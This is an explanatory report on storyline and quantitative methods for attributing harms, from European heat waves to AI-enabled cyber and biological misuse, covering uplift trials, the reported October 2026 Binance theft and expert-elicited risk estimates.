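Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026), in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, trained a neural network on 90 simulations from one climate model. Given a pattern of high and low pressure and a level of global warming, the network generates many possible temperature maps. The maps vary because the pressure pattern does not determine everything that affects temperature, such as soil dryness. The researchers tested the network on nudged simulations of a pre-industrial climate that were not in its training data. Its typical error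 was 0.91 °C, slightly more than the 0.84 °C for simulations of the actual climate. This test compares the network with another model's output rather than with real outcomes, because nobody can observe modern weather in a pre-industrial climate.

Loer and colleagues found that, under the same pressure pattern, heat like that of the 2003 European heat wave was about 1.3 °C more intense and 5.7 times more likely than in a pre-industrial climate. By 2053 the same pattern would bring a further 2.7 °C of heat, and heat like that of 2003 would be 3.2 times as likely as it was in 2003. Both ratios are uncertain because very few of the 100 generated maps were as hot as the real event. The 1.3 °C increase is about twice what van Garderen and colleagues found for 2003, but it covers only five days in August in a region centred on France.

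These ratios are still conditional on the pressure pattern. *A combined storyline-statistical approach for conditional extreme event attribution* (León-FonFay, Lemburg and colleagues, 2026) also estimated the probability of the pattern. The study first used nudged storylines to examine the Central European heat wave of 2018. It measured the heat wave's intensity by how far the daily maximum temperature rose above a threshold that only 5% of days at that time of year normally exceed. The average intensity was 0.5 °C in the pre-industrial storyline, 2.2 °C in the present one and 6.6 °C in a world 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

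León-FonFay and colleagues then searched 1,000 simulated years at each level of warming for similar weather patterns. They found about 250 each time, so the pattern occurs roughly once in four years at every level. In the present climate, about 1.6% of these cases were at least as hot as the real heat wave. Multiplying 1/4 by 1.6% gives 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years. They fitted a smooth curve to the data and estimated once in 277 years. In the world 4 °C warmer, a 2.2 °C heat wave would occur about once in 5 years and the 6.6 °C one about once in 26.

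The second figure is surprising because, if warming simply made every heat wave hotter by the amount in the storylines, the hottest storyline would be as rare in its own climate as the real event is today. León-FonFay and colleagues suggest that the storylines may be too mild because they change only the sea temperature and greenhouse gases. In the larger set of simulations, temperatures also varied more as the climate warmed, possibly because the soil was drier.

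None of the pre-industrial cases reached 2.2 °C, and León-FonFay and colleagues conclude that the heat wave could not have happened without human-caused warming. That conclusion is too strong for about 250 cases from one model. Their finding that the weather pattern stays equally common also depends on the model's unreliable simulation of circulation. It shows that the storyline is consistent with this model, but the real frequency of such patterns could still change. Feser and Shepherd suggest nudging models towards the circulation changes that scientists have begun to observe, which would reduce the reliance on models for circulation.

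### Conditions for a misuse storyline

A storyline of AI misuse can hold fixed the attacker's aim, skill and money, as well as the target and its defences, and vary access to the frontier model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) similarly starts by specifying each scenario's actor, target and type of attack. It argues that tests of a model's capabilities alone often miss how attackers behave and whom they choose to attack. Nobody can reliably predict who will want to cause a catastrophe, but a company can assume such a person exists and estimate what its model would add.

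The company also has to choose a baseline to compare access with. Murray and colleagues use one in which attackers make little or no use of AI, which suits a question about the total effect of AI on risk. For a decision about releasing one new model, a better baseline is the help that attackers can already get from older models and other sources. If those already provide most of the help, a comparison with no AI would overstate how much risk the new model adds.

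Access may change all of the conditions that a storyline holds fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It calculates expected harm from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Across the nine models, all of these factors contributed to uplift and none dominated. The estimates are tentative, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Still, a storyline about a single attempt could miss much of the increase in harm. If access raised each factor by 20%, the chance of success would be 1.2 times as high, but the expected harm would be 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as high.

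The analyst can avoid fixing a mediator by accident by defining each condition as it was before the attacker had access to the model. This matters most for skill. A storyline can fix the attacker's training and experience, but it has to let what the attacker can achieve with the model's help vary. If the analyst fixed the attacker's ability to complete each stage, the storyline would show almost no uplift, however capable the model was.

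The analyst can fix the attacker's starting budget but should let the number of attempts vary, because access may make each attempt cheaper. A criminal who profits from the first attacks may also have more to spend on later ones.

Holding the attacker's aim fixed leaves out people who would not have considered an attack until a model made it look feasible. A storyline about one determined attacker cannot show how many such people there are, so the analyst has to estimate that number separately or state that the result excludes them.

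Fixing the target excludes what Murray and colleagues call "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. An analyst can study target uplift with a second storyline in which the same attacker chooses a harder target. Comparing the two storylines shows whether the model makes the harder target worth attempting.

Whether to hold the defences fixed depends on who gets the model. If a company releases it to everyone, defenders can use it too, and may find and repair weaknesses sooner. A storyline that kept the old defences would then overstate the risk. Holding the defences fixed is more reasonable if an attacker has stolen a model that nobody else can use, at least until the defenders find out and respond.

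Records of real attacks are a poor way to measure the effect of access to AI, even when they show which attackers used it. Those attackers may already have been more skilled or better funded, which would partly explain their higher success rate. An uplift study can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which participants get access.

An uplift study with narrow conditions provides firmer evidence about fewer cases. Five conditions with three levels each, such as low, medium and high skill, produce 243 combinations, and a study of novices with little money covers only one or a few. Its result may not carry over to experts, because skill can affect how much AI helps. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weaker or stronger attackers more.

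The answer can depend on how the analyst expresses the uplift. Suppose access raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 5% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance is 50 times as high and the expert's only 1.5 times, yet the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice about 5. If every attacker made the same number of attempts, experts would account for most of the additional successes if the two groups were equal in size, but novices would if there were ten times as many of them. The storylines take the type of attacker as given, so an analyst who wants to turn these conditional estimates into overall risk also needs to know how common each type is.

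## Building the causal chain and testing each link

After choosing the fixed conditions and the varied factor, the analyst connects them to a harm. It helps to name the harm precisely. For a transit authority, "the subway stays closed for a month" is more useful than "the subway floods", because a flooded tunnel may reopen within days. The analyst can then work backward from the closure. To keep the subway closed that long, the water has to ruin equipment that takes weeks to replace, such as signals, and that equipment has to be in the tunnel when the water gets in.

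The analyst then works forward from the starting event, a hurricane offshore. The wind pushes the sea towards the city, and the water rises above street level near the lowest stations. The two halves of the chain should meet in the middle, but the analyst still has to explain how the water gets from the street into the tunnel.

Each link should take the form "given A, B follows because of C". For example, given seawater in the tunnel, trains cannot run for weeks because the water ruins the signals and crews need time to replace them. Stating the reason lets other people check the link and see where someone could break the chain. New York's transit authority broke this link by removing signal equipment from the tunnels before Hurricane Sandy.

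According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, most public scenarios of AI misuse do not cover the whole chain from hazard to harm, and most attempts to estimate the risk measure only what a model can do.

### Fault trees, event trees and causal networks

Safety engineers draw such chains in several standard ways. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back. It joins causes with AND if the harm needs all of them, and with OR if any one is enough. A small tree for the subway would be:

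month-long closure = (water enters through stations OR water enters through ventilation grates) AND signal equipment is in the tunnel

Both routes to the harm need the equipment to be in place, so removing it would block both, while sealing the stations would block only one. A fault tree suits an analyst who knows which harm to prevent and wants to find the safeguards that block the most routes to it.

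An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Suppose the sea has risen above street level. If the flood barriers hold, the subway reopens the next day. If they fail but crews have removed the signals, it reopens within a week, and if the signals are still there, it stays closed for a month. An event tree suits an analyst who knows the starting event and wants to see the possible outcomes.

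Both kinds of tree can hide a cause that acts in several places. A causal network shows it, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In a network of the 2011 Swiss flood, warm, moist air has one arrow to heavy rain and another to melting snow. Fresh snow also has an arrow to melting, and rain and melting both lead to the flood. An analyst who put rain and melting on separate branches of a fault tree might see heavy rain and heavy melting as a coincidence, even though the same air caused both. Analysts could make the same mistake when one AI model helps at several stages of an attack. The network also shows mediators, since any fixed condition with an arrow from the varied factor is one. Analysts can later turn the diagram into a Bayesian network by adding probabilities.

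### Reasoning from mechanism

Storyline reasoning is deterministic in the sense that the analyst argues each link from a mechanism instead of estimating how often one thing follows another. The outcome can still be uncertain. In *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, Shepherd (2019) explains why this suits unknown facts better than random events. Next winter's weather is partly random, and past records show roughly how often each kind of winter occurs. But how storm tracks respond to a given amount of warming has one true answer that nobody knows yet. Shepherd argues that researchers should not treat disagreement between climate models about that answer as randomness in the climate. They can assume one plausible answer, work out what follows, then repeat this for another. How much a particular model would help a particular attacker is a similar kind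 of unknown.

To find out whether a factor matters, the analyst removes it, keeps the fixed conditions the same, and asks whether the harm would still occur. Without the fresh snow, the Swiss flood would have had about 30% less water. The analyst would next have to find out how much water the side streams needed before they carried debris into the valley, because that determines whether the smaller flood would still have done serious damage.

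The removal test can mislead if the factor has a substitute. If water coming through either the stations or the grates would be enough to flood a tunnel, removing one route doesn't prevent the flood, and an analyst who tested them separately might conclude that neither mattered. The analyst should therefore also remove them together. Substitutes are a particular problem in storylines of misuse, because an attacker who fails at one step can look for another way.

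### What a link has to pass

Each link has to be consistent with the others. If an attacker has little money at the start, the storyline can't include expensive equipment halfway through unless some step supplies the money. Timing can also conflict, as when a two-week storyline contains a step that takes two months.

The link also needs a known mechanism, such as "the model finds flaws in the software faster than the defenders can repair them", rather than just "the attacker uses AI to break in". Researchers could measure how fast the model finds flaws and how fast the defenders repair them.

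A precedent shows that the step has happened at least once, perhaps as part of a different chain. A link without a precedent can stay in the chain, but its mechanism needs stronger support. A precedent is weak evidence if the conditions that made the step possible no longer hold.

Finally, the analyst should state in advance what observation would refute the link. In early 2025, for example, many people worried that a model that beats virologists at troubleshooting questions would give novices the expertise they need to do the laboratory work. One such model was OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A trial in which novices with such a model did no better than novices without it would count against this link, and researchers ran one in summer 2025.

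### Ranking the evidence

By default, analysts can rank the evidence for a link in an AI misuse chain from strongest to weakest: controlled trials of people with and without access to a model, reports of real incidents, realistic exercises, benchmarks, and expert opinion.

Controlled trials come first because researchers randomly assign who gets the model. Incident reports describe real attackers and real defences, but nobody can observe the same attack without AI, and the victim often writes the report. In a realistic exercise, experts might spend hours trying to plan an attack with a model's help. Such exercises cover long, multi-step tasks, but they often lack a comparison group, and nobody faces real obstacles.

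Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. They are quick and cheap, but they test the model without the person who would use it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models soon approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk. High scores do not show whether a model is dangerous. METR points out that benchmarks were more useful when models did worse than experts, because a low score helped to rule out danger.

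Expert opinion ranks last as evidence, although analysts often have nothing else. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they came out. According to METR, the results surprised most of those asked, and several lowered their estimates of the risk.

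The order has exceptions. A trial that had only ten participants, or that used a model two years out of date, may be weaker evidence than a careful incident report.

### Uplift trials in 2025 and 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 without it.

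The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are only weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the difference would not have been significant even if ten people had succeeded with AI, twice as many as without it.

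It was also unclear which link had failed. Many readers blamed the novices' lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one task. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) had finished the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used those. Only 29 people had ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) had finished.

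Part of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, when people only had to choose correctly and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The 41% may be somewhat too high as an estimate for everyone, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

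AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The design was less strict than Hong and colleagues', because ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it.

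Both trials used models of about the same generation, so the type of task probably explains much of the gap between their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. An analyst should not use the 4.16 figure for a link that consists of laboratory work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a smaller study, with ten participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, says this one found a trend in favour of AI but had too small a sample.

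The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the planning trials run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude with its safeguards removed. An outside firm graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

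In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, significantly fewer than those of the internet-only group, and those written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. An earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The groups were small, and the earlier one had four days instead of three, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one helps more than another.

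The results for Mythos Preview also show why the ranking of evidence matters. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable capability. The corresponding threshold in the trial was fewer than 1.8 critical errors, and people using the model made far more. An analyst with only the automated scores would have judged the link much stronger.

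These results also go out of date quickly. METR counted four new frontier models that appeared during Hong and colleagues' trial. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The trials also measure different things, since the 1.4 is a ratio of success rates and the 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy on test questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the usual colloquial label for such studies, partly because the label does not specify what they estimate.

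### The Binance theft of October 2026

Trials usually test one or two links, while a report of a real attack can cover a whole chain. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published an incident report five days later, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps of the attack.

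We can trace the chain back from the harm. To steal the money, the thieves needed the service that approves transfers to release it. For that they needed the credentials of people who work on the service, which required access to those people's computers. The chain is listed below in forward order.

| Date | What happened | Why it helped the attackers | AI tool reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool | They learned what the engineer worked on, and with whom | None |
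| September | A fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware | They gained a computer from which to reach colleagues | None |
| 20 October | The attackers took control of systems used by two wallet developers | They came within reach of the wallets | Binance's own internal AI tool |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the approval service | The service released the funds | None |

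Binance unintentionally ran a removal test in June. It detected the infection, replaced the engineer's computer and reset the credentials, but the theft still happened. The attackers kept the information they needed from the first break-in and found another way in through the job interview. Removal tests are difficult when there is an adversary because the adversary can substitute one route for another in this way.

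Several people attributed the theft to AI before Binance had published these steps. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted Eric Schiffer, who saw it as the start of a wave of AI hacking. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a Korean lawyer, acknowledged in a column that nobody had confirmed the use of AI, but thought it likely because the attackers had breached one of the world's leading exchanges. He inferred AI from the difficulty of the target and gave no mechanism. The published steps offer another explanation, that the attackers fooled an engineer and were patient.

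Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also blamed AI. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he told Yahoo Finance (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He made a similar point at the Oxford Union (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026).

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal thought only the use of the victim's AI tool on 20 October was new. He said of the other steps, which relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, "None of it required a model." The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) blames employees who wrote software with AI, which again makes AI part of the company's weakness rather than the attackers' skill.

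Zhao and Segal are partly answering different questions. A step that does not require a model may still be cheaper or quicker with one, and the attackers could have used AI to write the recruiter's messages or the malware without leaving a trace at Binance. The published steps support Segal's claim that the attackers did not need a model of their own. They neither support Zhao's claim in this case nor rule it out.

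It is harder to judge whether the theft depended on Binance's own AI tool. If the tool only sped up something the attackers could have done by hand from the computer they already controlled, they would probably have succeeded without it, perhaps a little later. If the tool had access that the second engineer lacked, removing the tool might have stopped them. Records of what it did on 20 October could show which was the case.

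Segal called the theft the first large publicly recorded incident in which attackers turned a company's own AI against it. Analysts can therefore use it as a precedent for a link that many misuse storylines lack. A storyline that varies only the attacker's access to a frontier model would omit this route, because it would treat the victim's AI tools as part of the fixed defences.

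## Putting numbers on a storyline

After testing each link, an analyst can add numbers to the chain. These numbers answer different questions, and people easily confuse them.

### Harm, uplift and overall risk

A storyline can give two numbers by itself: the size of the harm if the fixed conditions hold, and the change in that harm when the analyst changes the varied factor. In a storyline of AI misuse, that change is the uplift. To get the overall risk, the analyst also needs the probability of the conditions and an allowance for omitted pathways:

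overall risk = P(C₁) × H₁ + P(C₂) × H₂ + … + expected harm from omitted pathways

Each C is a different set of conditions, and each H is the expected harm if those conditions hold.

Suppose a storm would cause 100 million francs of flood damage in today's climate and 120 million in a warmer one. Warming adds 20 million francs to the damage. These figures all apply only if the storm happens, so none of them is the valley's expected annual loss. If the storm comes once in 50 years today, the average loss is 2 million francs a year. If warming also makes the weather pattern rarer, so that the storm comes once in 100 years, the average falls to 1.2 million, although each storm does more damage.

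León-FonFay and colleagues could count how often a weather pattern occurs in simulated years, but nobody can simulate attackers that way. Misuse analysts instead estimate how many attackers of a given kind exist and how often each one attempts an attack.

### From one attempt to a year of attacks

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

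A storyline describes one attempt, and analysts use it to estimate the chance of success and the damage. They combine these estimates with the numbers of attackers and attempts to get an annual figure. They estimate every factor twice, first for attackers without useful help from AI and then for attackers with it.

An invented example shows how the factors combine. Suppose 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, an attack has five steps, and each successful attack does $5 million of damage. Each step succeeds 50% of the time without AI and 70% of the time with it. With AI, 50 more people may also decide to try.

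| | Attackers | Chance per step | Chance that all five succeed | Successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 0.5 | 3.1% | 6.25 | $31 million |
| With AI, same attackers | 100 | 0.7 | 16.8% | 33.6 | $168 million |
| With AI, more attackers | 150 | 0.7 | 16.8% | 50.4 | $252 million |

AI makes each step only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but over five steps this makes the whole attack about 5.4 times (1.4⁵) as likely to succeed. The new attackers raise the total increase to about eightfold.

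The fivefold uplift would be the same with ten attackers or ten thousand. An analyst who has no idea how many attackers there are can still estimate how much AI improves one attacker's chances, but can't estimate the annual harm.

In their study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues made this calculation for small criminal groups that hold small businesses to ransom. They assumed 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, for a total of $102 million a year without AI. The overall chance of success was low because an attempt could fail at any of nine steps, even though the most likely success rate for each step was at least 50%, and as high as 90% for some.

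Recovery costs made up most of the damage, at $650,000 per attack. The researchers added $165,000 for ransoms, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The data behind these figures are poor. One industry survey put the average ransom at about four times another company's figure.

Murray and colleagues compared the result with an outside total. If all criminals of this kind earned as much as those in the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but it tests only the product of several factors, so an estimate that overstated the number of attempts and understated the success rate could still match the total. Chainalysis was also one of the sources for the 30% payment rate, so the comparison is not fully independent.

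### When steps succeed or fail together

The invented example treats the five steps as independent, so completing one step makes an attacker no more likely to complete the next. Suppose instead that the steps always succeed or fail together, perhaps because everything depends on whether the target has a competent security team. The chance of completing the attack then equals the chance of completing one step. Without AI, half of the 200 attempts succeed and cause $500 million of damage. With AI, 70% succeed and cause $700 million. Both totals are far higher than with independent steps, but the uplift falls from 5.4 to 1.4.

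Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time against the half of targets with weak defences, and 20% of the time against the half with strong defences. The average is still 50%. If AI raises these rates to 90% and 50%, the new average is 70%, as before.

| Relation between the steps | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $31 million | $168 million | 5.4 |
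| Both weak and strong targets | $164 million | $311 million | 1.9 |
| All succeed or fail together | $500 million | $700 million | 1.4 |

Almost all the successes without AI are against the weak targets, where attackers already do well and AI helps less. An analyst who multiplied the average success rates would miss this and report too little harm and too much uplift.

Assuming independence can also understate uplift, because AI can itself make the steps depend on each other when one model helps with all of them. If the steps were independent without AI, but with AI they either all succeeded or all failed, the harm would rise from $31 million to $700 million, an uplift of about 22.

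The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. In the example with weak and strong targets, and without AI, these probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%. They rise because an attacker who has got through several steps is probably facing a weak target. Multiplying them gives 16.4%, the correct chance of completing the attack.

Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional probabilities of this kind, so they can multiply the probabilities without assuming that the steps are independent. But the experts must consider only the attacks that have already reached the step in question. That is hard, and some of the data they work from describe businesses in general, such as a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery. In the invented example, an expert who gave the average of 50% for every step would get $31 million instead of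 $164 million.

The method still treats some other factors as independent. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals should want to try, but Murray and colleagues do not include this link. Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, but each link adds quantities for experts to estimate, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated estimates for these networks are already difficult to get.

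### Asking experts for estimates

Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn people's judgement into numbers. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the scenario and makes estimates alone. The group then discusses its disagreements, and each expert revises their estimates in private. The organisers combine the revised estimates without asking the group to agree.

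For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The range shows how unsure an expert is, and asking for it before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

To estimate the effect of AI, the organisers typically ask experts how likely the criminals would be to complete a step if their AI model could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Once experts have linked several levels of difficulty to a success rate, analysts can use a new AI model's score to estimate the criminals' chance of success. But no data exist to confirm the link between scores and success rates, so it rests on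 opinion.

The process is slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Detailed scenarios can also make people overestimate how likely an event is.

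An analyst could avoid much of this work by asking experts directly for the annual harm. Experts can then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as defenders spending more on security as their losses grow. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that dividing an attack into many steps omits some routes, and that experts may imagine different methods at different steps, in which case the combined estimate describes no real attack. They divide it anyway because narrow questions are easier to answer and the answers show where the experts disagree. If one expert estimates $100 million and another $1 billion, they may disagree only about the number of attackers, which a single question about annual harm would not show.

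### An expert and three false estimates

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, each with a written justification. They had changed three of the probabilities and rewritten the justifications to match.

| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
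| Running harmful software | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting valuable files | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

In all three cases the expert's view was closer to the original, and the researchers concluded that the review process worked as planned. The evidence for this is weak because they had warned the expert that some values might be false, which a normal reviewer would have no reason to suspect. They also published only the expert's responses to the three false estimates, so readers can't tell whether the expert objected to any of the nine genuine ones.

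The mild responses are also a concern, because the two estimates that the expert called "a little high" would together more than double the chance of completing the attack. A reviewer can find each number in a long chain roughly acceptable and still approve a total that is badly wrong.

### Combining ranges with Monte Carlo simulation

When experts give ranges, the analyst has to combine them. Multiplying all the lowest values, and then all the highest, usually gives too wide a range, because the product reaches either end only if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this. A computer randomly draws one value for each factor from its range, with values near the best guess more likely, and multiplies them. It repeats this many times, and the middle 90% of the results form the range for the product. Murray and colleagues drew 100,000 samples for each estimate.

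The best guess and the average can differ. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the researchers use a distribution with the average

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an attack most likely costs $5 million, but could cost as little as $1 million or as much as $15 million, the average is $6 million. The high end of the range pulls it up. An analyst who used only the best guesses would underestimate the expected harm.

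The simulation also has to allow for errors that are correlated across steps. Suppose an expert thinks the five steps in the invented example all have the same chance of success, somewhere between 30% and 70%. The annual harm could then range from $2.4 million to $168 million. If the computer draws a separate value for each step, the high and low values partly cancel out, and the average harm is $31 million. If it draws one value and uses it for all five, the average is $49 million. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values in a sample from the same expert, which preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic about every step.

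Running more samples makes the calculation more precise but adds no evidence. If all the experts left out the same obstacle, the estimate will still omit it after 100,000 samples.

### Results for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues had the resources to collect human estimates for only one of their nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. For the others they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, more than ten times as large in some comparisons, and nobody knows which group's estimates were more accurate.

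Expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, who trick people with fake messages. According to the simulated experts, AI was already good at writing personal messages and gathering information about victims.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts explained this by suggesting that skilled attackers might waste time on AI tools that mislead them. But part of the fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimate without AI. In the earlier example, narrowing the range from $1–15 million to $3–7 million would reduce the average damage from $6 million to $5 million, even though the best guess stayed the same. Neither result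 is therefore good evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

For ransomware against small businesses, the simulated experts' estimates of annual harm were as follows.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that can do every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

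The $103 million figure is not comparable to the $102 million without AI, even though they are almost identical. The researchers got the $102 million by multiplying best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. A fair estimate of uplift has to use the average in both cases.

For late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. An analyst may still be able to tell whether better AI would increase the harm, because much of the uncertainty is common to both rows. If nobody knew whether there were 10 criminal groups or 1,000, both totals would vary a hundredfold while the ratio between them stayed the same. To get a range for the uplift, an analyst should calculate the ratio within each simulated sample.

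These ranges describe uncertainty about the average harm, so a single bad year could be worse than the 95th percentile. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates rare, extremely damaging attacks, and recommend modelling those separately. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) presents a risk model for one such danger, self-spreading software like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017.

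The results also depend on the assumptions that attackers have full use of the AI model with no working safeguards and that defenders do not improve their security in response. Frontier models have advanced a long way since late 2025, so the first row of the table no longer describes the best AI that attackers might use.

Some of the estimates may become testable. One of the ransomware models predicts that each group will launch substantially more attacks once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. If no increase appears, that will count against the model, but the cause of an increase would be harder to establish because AI and criminal methods are changing at the same time. The researchers also hope to publish predictions before uplift studies report their results, which would be a cleaner test.

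### Estimates for biological misuse

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic. Its model starts with the number of people at different levels of scientific training. It then estimates how many of them could make a virus, how many of those would be stopped, and how many would try in a given year. The model's last two factors are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

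Righetti then estimates the risk if AI passed two tests. In a controlled trial, it would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. An expert panel would also have to judge that it helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. If AI passed both tests and nobody introduced new safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths per year would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). If AI could also help people discover dangerous viruses, expected deaths might reach 50,000.

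The number of people able to carry out an attack would grow elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic would grow only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training than biologists with PhDs, and in Righetti's model they are less likely to attempt an attack. This is so even though AI doubles the rate of attempts among people without a biology PhD in the model.

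Unlike a storyline, this estimate includes how often people attack. It is still conditional, because it takes AI capabilities as given and leaves out states and larger groups. Hong and colleagues' trial gave no sign that mid-2025 AI models could pass the laboratory test, but later models might.

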